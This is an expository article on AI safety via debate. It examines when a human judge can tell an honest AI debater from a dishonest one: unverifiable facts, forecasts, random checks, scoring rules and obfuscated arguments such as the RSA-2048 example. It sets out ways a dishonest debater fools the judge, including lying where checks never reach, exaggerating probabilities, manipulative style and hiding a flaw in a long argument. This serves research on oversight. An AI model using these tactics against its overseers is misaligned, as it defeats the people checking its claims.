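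*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote in 2026, argues that such judgments are common throughout alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It calls a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria and an answer on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a theorem. *Fuzzy* tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. The paper mainly concerns *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

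Alignment research contains so many judgment calls partly because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. They can't give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system they plan to use.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its next AI agent is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. Researchers run an experiment on a different model trained to misbehave. A debate about the new agent could end on how relevant that experiment is. Both debaters may agree on everything that happened in it, so the judge has to decide how much weight to give it. If the judge gives it too much, every safety assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong.

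*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that current oversight methods, including debate, assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each subtask. According to the paper, experts will probably keep disagreeing about some subtasks. Breaking up the task can still help if people find each piece easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true in alignment research is an open question. In debate, even the hardest pieces must be easy enough to judge, because a dishonest debater will look for them.

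Scientists have made bad judgment calls and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. An alignment researcher may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because a company could release a dangerous system before anyone discovers it.

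Better procedures might improve the judges' decisions. The paper mentions one, the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. But it says such measures probably won't be enough by themselves, since human judgment has limits.

The paper proposes testing oversight methods on fuzzy tasks by using questions that experts can judge reliably but other people cannot. Another option is finished research whose results appeared after a model's training data ends, so that researchers know the outcome but the model does not. Both would show whether debate helps a weaker judge reach a known answer. When experts still disagree on a question, researchers would have no answer to compare with the judge's verdict.

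## What happens when the last claim is a fact the judge cannot check?

A coin flip always has a right answer, whereas a dispute about whether a risk is small may not. But if the coin lands in a locked room, and Alice says heads and Bob says tails, the judge can't see who is right. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it is impossible to debate a coin flip usefully if nobody ever reveals the coin.

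### Why argument cannot replace the observation

Suppose both debaters saw the coin. If it landed heads, the honest debater says heads and the dishonest one says tails. If it landed tails, they swap. Either way, the judge hears one confident "heads" and one confident "tails". If the dishonest debater can imitate the honest one perfectly, the judge is equally likely to read the same transcript in both cases. By Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise probabilities in light of evidence, the odds then stay where they were:

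P(heads | transcript) / P(tails | transcript) = P(heads) / P(tails).

If the judge picks heads with probability *r*, the honest debater wins with probability *r* when the coin shows heads and 1 − *r* when it shows tails. For a fair coin, these probabilities average one half for any *r*, so there is no truth advantage. Longer debates don't change this, because the dishonest debater can imitate every extra statement.

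A loaded coin can make the result look better than it is. If the judge knows the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the judge does best by always picking heads and is right 70% of the time. But a model trained on these verdicts learns to say heads regardless of what it saw.

Most facts are less isolated than a coin flip. In the game with the photograph, a lie about the cat's eye soon needed more lies to support it. But a lie that conflicts with other facts only hurts the liar if the judge knows or can find out one of those facts. Otherwise the liar can lie about them too.

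### What the judge falls back on

A judge who cannot observe the fact has to rely on prior belief and on how the debaters present their cases. Two experiments from October 2026 give some idea of how much each matters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used little-known facts about science and technology. For example, someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research rather than limiting an existing market. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with the wrong general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three short turns each, with no privileged documents to quote.

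Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful. So argument can help people judge facts they haven't observed, presumably because it reminds them of things they know. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing at random.

Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, moved further towards whatever belief the researchers gave it. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was correct and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a wrong belief, its accuracy instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers put these beliefs in the models' instructions, so the results may partly reflect the models following those instructions.

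*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested how style affected 369 human judges, who had not read the detective stories being debated. One AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Neither could invent facts, but in most debates one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change of style might matter less, but a debater trained to win would also keep the styles that worked.

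Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the whole gap. There were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so some of the gap could come from two of the stories being harder. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. The study did not test whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would help.

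### Evidence the debaters can show

Whether the judge can do better depends on where the missing evidence is. Suppose a city asks whether an old bridge can stay open, and the debate comes down to whether the steel anchor at its north end is cracked. The evidence may be in a photograph an inspector took last month. It may not exist yet, because nobody has looked and X-raying the anchor would mean closing the bridge for a day. It may have been in a sensor feed that the debaters read and the city has since deleted. Or it may be in the model itself, which has learned from thousands of vibration records to recognise a cracked anchor but cannot explain how it does so.

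The photograph is the easy case, because a debater can show it to the judge. For questions that come with more material than a person could take in, such as the whole internet or a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky, Irving and colleagues proposed that the debaters reveal only the part they disagree about. Often they don't need to reveal even that. In the photograph game, Alice could describe as many pixels as she liked. Bob could win by revealing any pixel she lied about, so if he revealed nothing, he was admitting that she had told the truth. The judge could then accept claims about many pixels without seeing them.

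This works only if a debater cannot fake the evidence. A debater could show the judge a photograph of a different anchor, or one from ten years ago. The developer has to prevent this outside the debate, for example by letting debaters retrieve files only from the inspector's own archive.

A claim can be simple and still be impossible for the judge to check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analyses "feature debates", in which debaters may make statements only about elementary features of the world. A reading from the deleted sensor is about as elementary as a feature can be, but the judge can't look at it.

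Judges may also lack access to evidence that exists. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI debaters could cite evidence when arguing over claims about COVID-19. The judges could not consult the scientific articles, so they had no direct way to tell an accurate citation from an invented one. In some other experiments, software confirms that a quotation is genuine.

Barnes and colleagues decided to avoid questions that depended on observation alone in their physics trials, because they did not expect debate to work when a debater could only say, in effect, "I have empirical evidence". They had run into trouble with a question about slinkies, which are toy springs. Videos showed definitively what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily find a convincing explanation of why. Avoiding such questions was reasonable in a study of reasoning,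 and a judge who could watch the video would hardly need a debate. But the trials therefore provide no evidence about judges who have to take an observation on trust.

### The judge from 1800

In an online exchange about the limits of debate, one critic imagined travelling back to 1800 and telling a random person, "Today I played Fortnite" (an online video game), while an equally well-informed opponent denies it. The person judging the debate knows nothing of computers or the internet. A long argument might still connect such an unfamiliar claim to something the judge can observe, but the critic thought it would be hard even to begin persuading them.

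Rohin Shah replied that the judge does not have to understand any of this, as long as there is a claim tree that supports the statement with things the judge already knows or can easily verify. The tree might have 2^1000 claims, but the debate would follow only one path through it. If the opponent denied that electricity exists, for example, the debate might end on whether two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other slightly. Rubber balloons had not been invented in 1800, but two glass rods rubbed with silk would also work. The critic accepted this and withdrew most of the objection.

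Shah's reply works for electricity because electricity behaved the same way in 1800 as it does now, so the judge can observe it. But the traveller also claims that a particular event took place. The critic noted that playing Fortnite has to be possible and that the traveller has to have played it, and Shah answered that the opponent must choose one of these to attack. A clever opponent would therefore accept electricity, computers and the game, and deny only that the traveller played it today. No experiment in 1800 could settle that. The traveller could offer supporting claims, such as that the screen was on at nine o'clock, but the judge can't check those either. Even a huge tree of arguments can't make up for an observation the judge is unable to make.

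In another exchange, a critic imagined an inventor whose box supposedly produces electricity forever. The judge is your boss, who is impressed after seeing the box produce a little electricity. Shah suggested breaking down the claim that such machines are impossible until the debate reached an experiment the boss could perform. The critic doubted that any practical number of experiments would be enough unless the boss understood abstract ideas such as entropy.

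Shah then sketched an argument with subclaims such as "the principle has been tested many times" and "there is an overwhelming scientific consensus behind it". The boss did not watch those tests, so he has to trust scientists and their records. That is usually reasonable, since people learn most of what they know this way, but it means the judge needs trustworthy records as well as good arguments. Shah thought a larger debate could probably avoid appeals to authority, though he found it harder to describe.

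He also pointed out that debate is meant to produce the best answer the AI's knowledge allows, which may not be the true one. If neither debater knows whether the anchor is cracked, even a perfect judge would not help.

### Checking some claims at random

Evidence may be slow or expensive to gather. The Fortnite critic mentioned disputes about nature and nurture, where a debater might need studies that last several generations. X-raying the anchor would cost much less, but still too much to do after every debate. The developer can instead check some claims at random and penalise any lies it finds.

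Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, Alice gains *g* from a lie nobody catches and loses *L* if the developer catches her. If the developer checks her claim with probability *p*, and a check always exposes a lie, her expected gain from lying is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*.

Lying stops paying when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*g*, which is the same as saying that *p* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *L*).

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Lying stops paying when the developer checks more than |
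|---|---|
| Equal | 1 claim in 2 |
| 3 times as large | 1 claim in 4 |
| 9 times as large | 1 claim in 10 |
| 99 times as large | 1 claim in 100 |

If a win earns one point, a defeat loses one point, and Alice would break even by being honest, then *g* and *L* are equal and the developer has to check more than half of her claims. With a heavier penalty, the developer can check fewer. Irving and colleagues suggested, for a different purpose, that judges could award any score between −1 and 1, with the other debater receiving the opposite. On that scale, a developer could give 0.1 for an ordinary win and −0.9 for a lie it catches, and would then need to check just over a tenth of the claims.

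The developer has to check more claims if the checks are imperfect. If the X-ray finds only 80% of cracks, the developer has to check more than 12.5% of the claims, compared with more than 10% if the checks were perfect. Heavy penalties also apply to honest mistakes, so Alice may be reluctant to state something she is 90% sure of.

The developer must also apply the required probability to each claim a debater might lie about. Suppose it checks 20% of all claims, but never those whose checks require closing a bridge. If Alice can work this out, *p* is zero for her claim about the anchor, and she can safely lie about it while telling the truth elsewhere. An average checking rate can therefore mislead, just as a judge's average accuracy can.

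An opponent who knows the truth can make checking much more efficient. If Bob knows the anchor is cracked, he can ask for the X-ray. After enough training, Alice might stop lying about anything Bob could have checked, and the developer would rarely have to pay for a check. Random checks remain useful when Bob does not know the truth either.

Some facts can never be checked. For example, a judge cannot check whether two people spoke in a garden years ago if there is no recording and both have since died. Here *p* is zero, so Alice expects to gain *g* by lying, no matter how large the penalty is. The judge also cannot check a claim about the future today, but may only have to wait.

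### Evidence only the debaters have

The judge cannot check the deleted sensor feed, even though both debaters remember it. Irving and colleagues proposed letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it works. They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob would know that Alice was lying about the feed, but the judge would have only Bob's word for it.

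Cross-examination could help if Alice has made up a series of readings, because copies of her might give different answers. But she could report every reading correctly except the one that reveals the crack, and each copy could tell the same small lie. Bob and Alice would agree on all the other readings, so the judge could accept those, and the debate would then depend on one number that only the two debaters can see.

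The best remedy is usually to keep the data. If the city had stored the feed where the debaters could not alter it, either one could have shown the judge the reading. A developer who plans to use debate therefore has a reason to record what its systems observe, even when nobody expects to read most of it.

### Knowledge without an argument

The model that recognises cracked anchors from their vibrations has a different problem, because it may have no particular reading to show. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that knowledge a model has absorbed from many examples may not have a simple explanation, or the debater may not know how to give one. It compares such knowledge to an expert's intuition, knowledge of a language, and practical know-how. It suggests that researchers may need to test debate separately on questions that depend on this knowledge, or find other ways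 to extract it.

Irving and colleagues were similarly unsure about concepts that people use but can't formalise. They suggested that people may not want answers nobody can explain, since these may be less trustworthy. A city might be willing to do without such answers about a bridge that has a cheap alternative, but a reliable warning could still save lives even without an explanation.

An honest debater could support its intuition with a track record that the judge can check. For example, the model might have judged 200 other anchors before engineers opened them up, and been right about 190. But both debaters are copies of the same model. Alice can say that her intuition finds no crack, Bob can say that his does, and both can cite this record. The model earned it when it had no side to defend, so the judge cannot use it to tell which debater is reporting the intuition truthfully.

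The developer could ask the model directly, outside the debate, but that raises the problem described in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Developers can only train a model on questions that people can answer, and a model that answers those truthfully may not be truthful about the rest. Imitative generalisation aims to produce the answers a person would give after learning from all the model's training data. People would supervise how the model applies that knowledge to new questions, instead of hoping that its honesty extends to them. If this worked, the judge could use what the model knows about vibrations to assess the anchor. But the proposal has serious open questions, and its description calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

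### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

When nobody can establish the answer, the best verdict may be that the question is open. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. They considered this important because a question too hard for debate could otherwise produce a misleading answer that looks like any other, and "successful lies could be disastrous."

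The debater must justify the admission, or it could answer every question that way. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets.

In some games, the players can test a claim of ignorance by playing the game out. Suppose a debate allows 100 moves, and Alice says the game they are analysing will take too long to resolve. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. If he can't, Alice has shown that the answer depends on lines of play too long for the debate.

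In the bridge example, Alice might say that nobody can tell whether the anchor is cracked. If Bob produces the inspector's photograph, he wins. If the only evidence was in the deleted feed, Bob remembers the crack but cannot prove it, so Alice wins even though her claim is false. A judge who believed Bob's account of the feed would also let him win when he had made it up. Rewarding claims of ignorance protects the judge from invented evidence, but the judge also loses whatever the debaters know and cannot prove.

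A dishonest debater who is about to lose can plead ignorance to avoid a true answer. When ignorance is justified, a dishonest debater can claim to know the answer and hope the judge prefers confidence to doubt. What happens after an undecided debate also matters. If the city closes any bridge it is unsure about, a debater who wants a bridge closed only has to create doubt. The same tactic works for a debater who wants the bridge open if the city's policy is to keep such bridges open.

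Irving and colleagues worried that trained debaters might settle on arguing that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice should admit ignorance but doesn't, and Bob cannot win by pointing this out.

The judge could also decline to decide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* pooled two groups of human judges, who were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Among verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85% left only 27.6% of the verdicts and raised accuracy only to 75%. Discarding the less confident verdicts would remove many mistakes, but about a quarter of the most confident ones would still be wrong.

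## What happens when the last claim is a forecast?

A town asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, whether it should build a reservoir. After several rounds, they disagree about only one claim, that the reservoir would prevent water rationing for the next 20 years. If the town builds it, everyone will eventually learn the answer, but the judge has to score the debate today.

Any debate about a plan can end in a forecast, because judging a plan means judging its consequences. When a model recommends a plan because of the results it expects, Barnes and Christiano wanted it to tell people what those results are. A supervisor could then reject a plan whose results the model knew people would dislike. They expected this to be hard when nobody has the right answers to train on, since the incentives would probably favour whatever sounds plausible to the supervisor.

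An honest debater can rarely call a forecast true or false. It can usually only give a probability, so the judge needs a fair way to score probabilities.

### Scoring a probability

When the last claim is a forecast, picking a winner does not work, because training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome a higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

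Barnes and Christiano instead trained for the highest expected score under a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a debater the best expected score for reporting its true belief. One such rule is the logarithmic score. A debater who gives an event probability *r* scores ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. If the debater believes the probability is *p*, it expects to score

*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*).

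The slope of this expression as *r* changes is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only when *r* equals *p*. Any other report lowers the expected score. To keep the game zero-sum, each debater's result can be its own score minus its opponent's. The table applies this to the example, with scores in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Does the event happen? | Probability | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% | Honest debater's lead |
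|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.020 |
| No | 2% | −3.91 | −9.21 | 5.30 |
| On average | | −0.098 | −0.184 | 0.086 |

The dishonest debater still scores slightly higher in most debates, but a single miss, where the event doesn't happen, cancels the gain from more than 260 debates where it does. Training therefore has to run long enough for misses to occur. After 100 independent debates like this one, there is still a 13% chance that every event happened and the dishonest debater is ahead.

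Forecasters more often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The Brier score is also proper, but it barely separates the two debaters here. The honest debater's score is better by only 0.0004 on average, because the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the error in the reported probability. For a plan with a small chance of disaster, the logarithmic score gives a debater a much stronger reason not to round that chance down to zero.

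### When the judge stands in for the outcome

Both scores need an outcome, and the town won't have one for 20 years. The obvious substitute is the judge's opinion. Suppose the reservoir has a 60% chance of preventing rationing, but the judge likes large projects and would answer "yes" 90% of the time. Bob honestly says 60% and Alice says 90%.

| What settles the score | Chance of "yes" | Bob's average (says 60%) | Alice's average (says 90%) | Who leads |
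|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the town | 60% | −0.67 | −0.98 | Bob, by 0.31 |
| The judge's opinion | 90% | −0.55 | −0.33 | Alice, by 0.23 |

The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards debaters for predicting the judge. Bob would do best by saying 90% too, whatever he believes about the reservoir. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no would not help, because a judge who said 90% would produce the same average scores.

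The debaters can also change the judge's mind, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather. If the judge began with the correct 60%, Alice would only need to raise the chance of a "yes" to about 77% to benefit from exaggerating. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), one-sided AI-written arguments for implausible answers led people to rate those answers as more plausible on average.

A careful judge might ask which debater gives better reasons, but people aren't always good at judging this. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which participants explained their forecasts and others rated the explanations. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts but 0.62 with the length of the explanations, even though forecasts with longer explanations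 were no more accurate. When an AI model scored the explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, its correlation with accuracy on the same forecasts was 0.23.

People did considerably better at recognising good forecasters over many questions, and in a second dataset their ratings of single forecasts were about as informative as the AI's. But the tournament rewarded accuracy, so its forecasters had little reason to write explanations that would fool a rater, whereas a debater trained on the judge's opinion would have a strong incentive to do so.

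### Steering the choice of plan

Even if the town is willing to wait, it will only see the results of the plan it chooses. A forecaster might exploit this by steering the town towards a plan whose results are easy to predict.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses two plans to illustrate the problem. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. The decision-maker will pick whichever plan the forecaster rates higher. If a lone forecaster tells the truth, the decision-maker picks the first plan, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first plan a 20% chance and honestly gives the second 25%, the decision-maker picks the second, worse plan. The forecaster's expected score then rises to −0.56, because a likely failure is easier to predict than an even chance.

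Zero-sum competition removes this incentive. Suppose Alice tells the same lie while Bob forecasts honestly, and the decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast for each plan. Bob's 50% forecast keeps the first plan ahead, and Alice loses to him by 0.22 on average. Even if she had steered the decision, she would have gained no advantage over Bob, because the second plan would have been easier for both of them to predict. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best plan and both forecasters are honest about it, though they have only a weak incentive to be honest about the rejected plan.

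This is an advantage of debate over asking a single model. However, the proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and that someone eventually observes the outcome. It also assumes that forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of plan. If the judge's opinion is used in place of the outcome, Alice can change that opinion just by being persuasive, and the protection no longer holds.

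### Waiting, or practising on short forecasts

The simplest remedy is to delay the score until the outcome is known. This works for a forecast about next week. For the reservoir forecast, the developer would have to wait 20 years for the score, and would have replaced the model it was training long before then. Random checks can reduce the amount of checking needed, but they cannot shorten this wait.

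Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using questions about the past. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) poses each question as of an earlier date, lets an AI agent research it in an archive, and scores the agent's probability against what happened. The score is valid only if the model did not learn the outcome in training, which is difficult to confirm without good information about its training data.

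Training on past outcomes improves forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a fairly small model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, along with related news headlines. The model matched or beat the accuracy of much stronger models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1. In a simulation, betting on its forecasts earned a return of more than 10%. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the model was trained on over 110,000 events. *FutureWorld* itself trains agents on a continuing stream of new questions as their answers come in.

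A developer could train debaters this way on forecasts that resolve within weeks and hope they remain honest about the next 20 years. A model that has learned to report what it expects might well do so over any time range. But a debater that can distinguish the forecasts that will be scored could be honest only about those. Even an honest debater may have learned skills that don't carry over to long-range forecasts. Next month's water level depends mostly on this month's, while rationing in 2046 depends on the climate, the town's growth and decisions not yet made. Success on market questions is therefore weak evidence that a debater can predict rationing decades ahead.

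A forecaster can also get a good average score with bad probabilities. One who says 95% for events that happen 80% of the time, and 5% for events that happen 20% of the time, gets a Brier score of about 0.18, which is better than 0.25. But a town that trusted the forecaster's 95% might not pay for a backup pipeline it needs. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* therefore also groups forecasts by their stated probability and checks how often the events in each group happened.

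### Using a base rate

The debaters could ask how often similar reservoirs have succeeded instead of predicting whether this one will. That proportion is called a *base rate*, and the judge may be able to check it against past records.

Suppose the region has 20 reservoirs that are old enough to judge, and 12 of them prevented rationing for 20 years. Bob cites this base rate of 60%. Alice replies that only the 10 with modern designs are comparable, and 9 of those succeeded, which gives 90%. Both report the records correctly, but they disagree about the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the new one belongs with. Bob may answer that the modern reservoirs were all on larger rivers. The judge must then decide which similarities matter most, so the debate now ends in a judgment call instead of a forecast.

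The developer could limit this by fixing the reference class before the debaters see the records, so that neither can pick the class whose base rate best suits its case. But if forecasts are then scored against the base rate instead of the outcome, a debater does best by repeating the base rate. An honest debater who knows that the proposed site leaks would lose points for accounting for the leak.

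Forecasts that use details of the case can do much better than a base rate. In *rTaste* (2026), AI research agents designed experiments and forecast their results. A base rate taken from the other experiments got a Brier score of 0.240, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time. The agents scored 0.192. The average forecast of six AI judges scored 0.179, although the judges had seen only the paper behind each experiment and the agents' registered plans. The judges forecast at least as well as the agents that designed the experiments, which is encouraging, but nobody was trying to mislead them.

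Base rates are probably more useful as evidence in a debate than as a replacement for the outcome. Karvetski and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for their AI model that lists the use of a comparison class as a sign of good reasoning, and earlier research found that forecasters who used one tended to be more accurate. A judge could reasonably ask a debater who says 90% to explain why this reservoir should do better than the other 20.

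### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Nobody can yet say whether Alice's 90% is right, but Bob may be able to show that it contradicts her other forecasts. He asks her for the chance of a severe drought in the next 20 years, and she says 50%. He asks how likely the reservoir is to prevent rationing if that drought comes, and she says 60%. Even if rationing never happens without a drought, her answers allow at most

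0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The judge can verify this arithmetic without knowing anything about reservoirs.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks of this kind and measured each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, the bettor can sell it one ticket on each party for 60 cents, where a ticket pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins.

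They then compared the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Yes" and "no" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
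| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent, and Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve their accuracy. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

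Rewarding consistency alone is therefore risky. Alice can make her forecasts consistent with her 90% by raising the reservoir's chance in a drought from 60% to 80%. The check still helps, because she now has to defend a second exaggeration, and records of how similar reservoirs coped with droughts may contradict it. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary pick the checks it expects a forecaster to fail, and Bob is well placed to do this. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that researchers can compare models on long-range forecasts before the answers are known.

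### Markets that settle without an outcome

An ordinary prediction market pays people according to what happens. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed one that can pay people even if nobody ever learns the outcome.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with some fixed probability, say 10%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. The market pays everyone else based on how much closer their report was to the final forecast than the previous report was, as measured by a logarithmic score. Under the model's assumptions, everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium.

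This resembles the scheme in which Alice beat Bob by agreeing with the judge, with the final forecaster in the judge's place. Unlike the judge, the final forecaster has seen every earlier report and also has private information. An early forecaster is also unlikely to mislead the final one if there are enough other reports in between.

The proof assumes that the forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and each have evidence that is independent of the others' given the outcome. Two copies of one model do not meet these conditions. If their shared training makes their forecasts about reservoirs too optimistic, a third copy that forecasts last will probably make the same mistake and reward them for it. Putting the human judge last would bring back the original problem, because the judge knows less than the debaters.

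Some researchers have proposed settling an ordinary market at its final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) expresses doubts about this. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market's forecasts were right 75% of the time, but the traders had expected real results to decide their bets. If traders know that only the price matters, they have a reason to guess what other traders will pay and may ignore whether the findings will replicate.

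A related method, *peer prediction*, rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. For example, a model might assign a 50% chance to Carol forecasting rationing, then raise this to 80% when given Alice's answer. If Carol does forecast rationing, Alice's reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used this reward to retrain a model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful, and the model recovered most of its lost truthfulness. The model that calculated the rewards was about 60 times smaller than the one being retrained.

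The result is striking for anyone who hopes to supervise strong models with weak ones. However, the theory requires either shared prior beliefs or a large and varied pool of participants, and it guarantees only that models will report what they believe. If every model in the pool is wrong about reservoirs in the same way, their honest reports will agree and still mislead the town.

### When forecasters talk to each other

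Argument may also improve forecasts. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three AI models 202 questions about events after the models' training data ended. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and revised its own. When the three models came from different companies and had the same information, revising reduced their error by about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

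Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different companies discuss the 2026 World Cup until they agreed on each forecast. The agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of the models' separate ones. They were also statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the prices on a real-money betting market, even though those prices reflected at least a year of extra news. The comparison covers only 44 events, and the favourite won 35 of them, so it could easily miss a modest difference. One of the three models, forecasting alone, did better than the groups.

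In both experiments the models cooperated, rather than arguing assigned sides before a judge. Debate would normally pit two copies of the same model against each other, and in Schneider and Schramm's experiment, groups of copies were the ones that gained nothing from discussion. Assigning copies opposite sides might produce objections that cooperating copies never raise, but it would also give one of them an incentive to exaggerate.

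## Is it enough that every single claim can be judged?

A dishonest debater can win even if the judge decides every leaf claim correctly, because the judge rules only on the leaf that the debate reaches. The backward induction assumed that Bob can tell which of Alice's subclaims is false and steer the debate towards it. If he knows her conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step, he will probably lead the judge to a true leaf, and the judge will correctly rule against him.

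Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

### A number that is hard to factor

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly test whether a number of this size is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Both debaters can therefore learn that RSA-2048 is not prime without learning what divides it.

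Alice claims that it is prime anyway. In a slightly tidied version of the example, she only has to rule out factors up to the number's square root, since any number that isn't prime has one there. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

- No prime below X divides RSA-2048.
- No prime from X up to the square root divides RSA-2048.

Exactly one of these is false, and Alice chooses X so that either could be the false one. Bob can only guess which, because a reliable way to tell would let him factor the number. Alice then splits the range he picked in the same way. Bob reaches the factor only if he guesses right about a thousand times in a row. Otherwise the debate ends on a number that does not divide RSA-2048, and the judge correctly accepts Alice's last claim.

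When the debaters were counting primes between 81 and 96, Bob could count the primes in each half himself, so he always knew where the error was.

Now suppose Alice truthfully says that RSA-2048 is not prime. She reports the result of the primality test. To prove that the test works, she claims that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is reliable. Bob, now the dishonest debater, replies that one of these steps must be wrong, though he can't say which.

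Alice defends a long argument, and Bob insists that it has a flaw he can't locate. The judge hears much the same exchange whether the argument is honest or dishonest. Checking a single step hardly helps to tell the two apart, because every step of the honest argument is true and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

The judge can still resolve this example, because searching the proof that the test works for flaws is much easier than searching the list of possible factors. If nobody can find a flaw in the proof, it probably has none. Barnes and Christiano did not expect RSA-2048 itself to defeat debate. They were more worried about their physics questions because, as far as they could tell, every one allowed an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one.

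### A recipe for hiding the flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a general method, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows. She then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Bob knows that F is false but not whether A is true, so he doesn't know which claim to attack.

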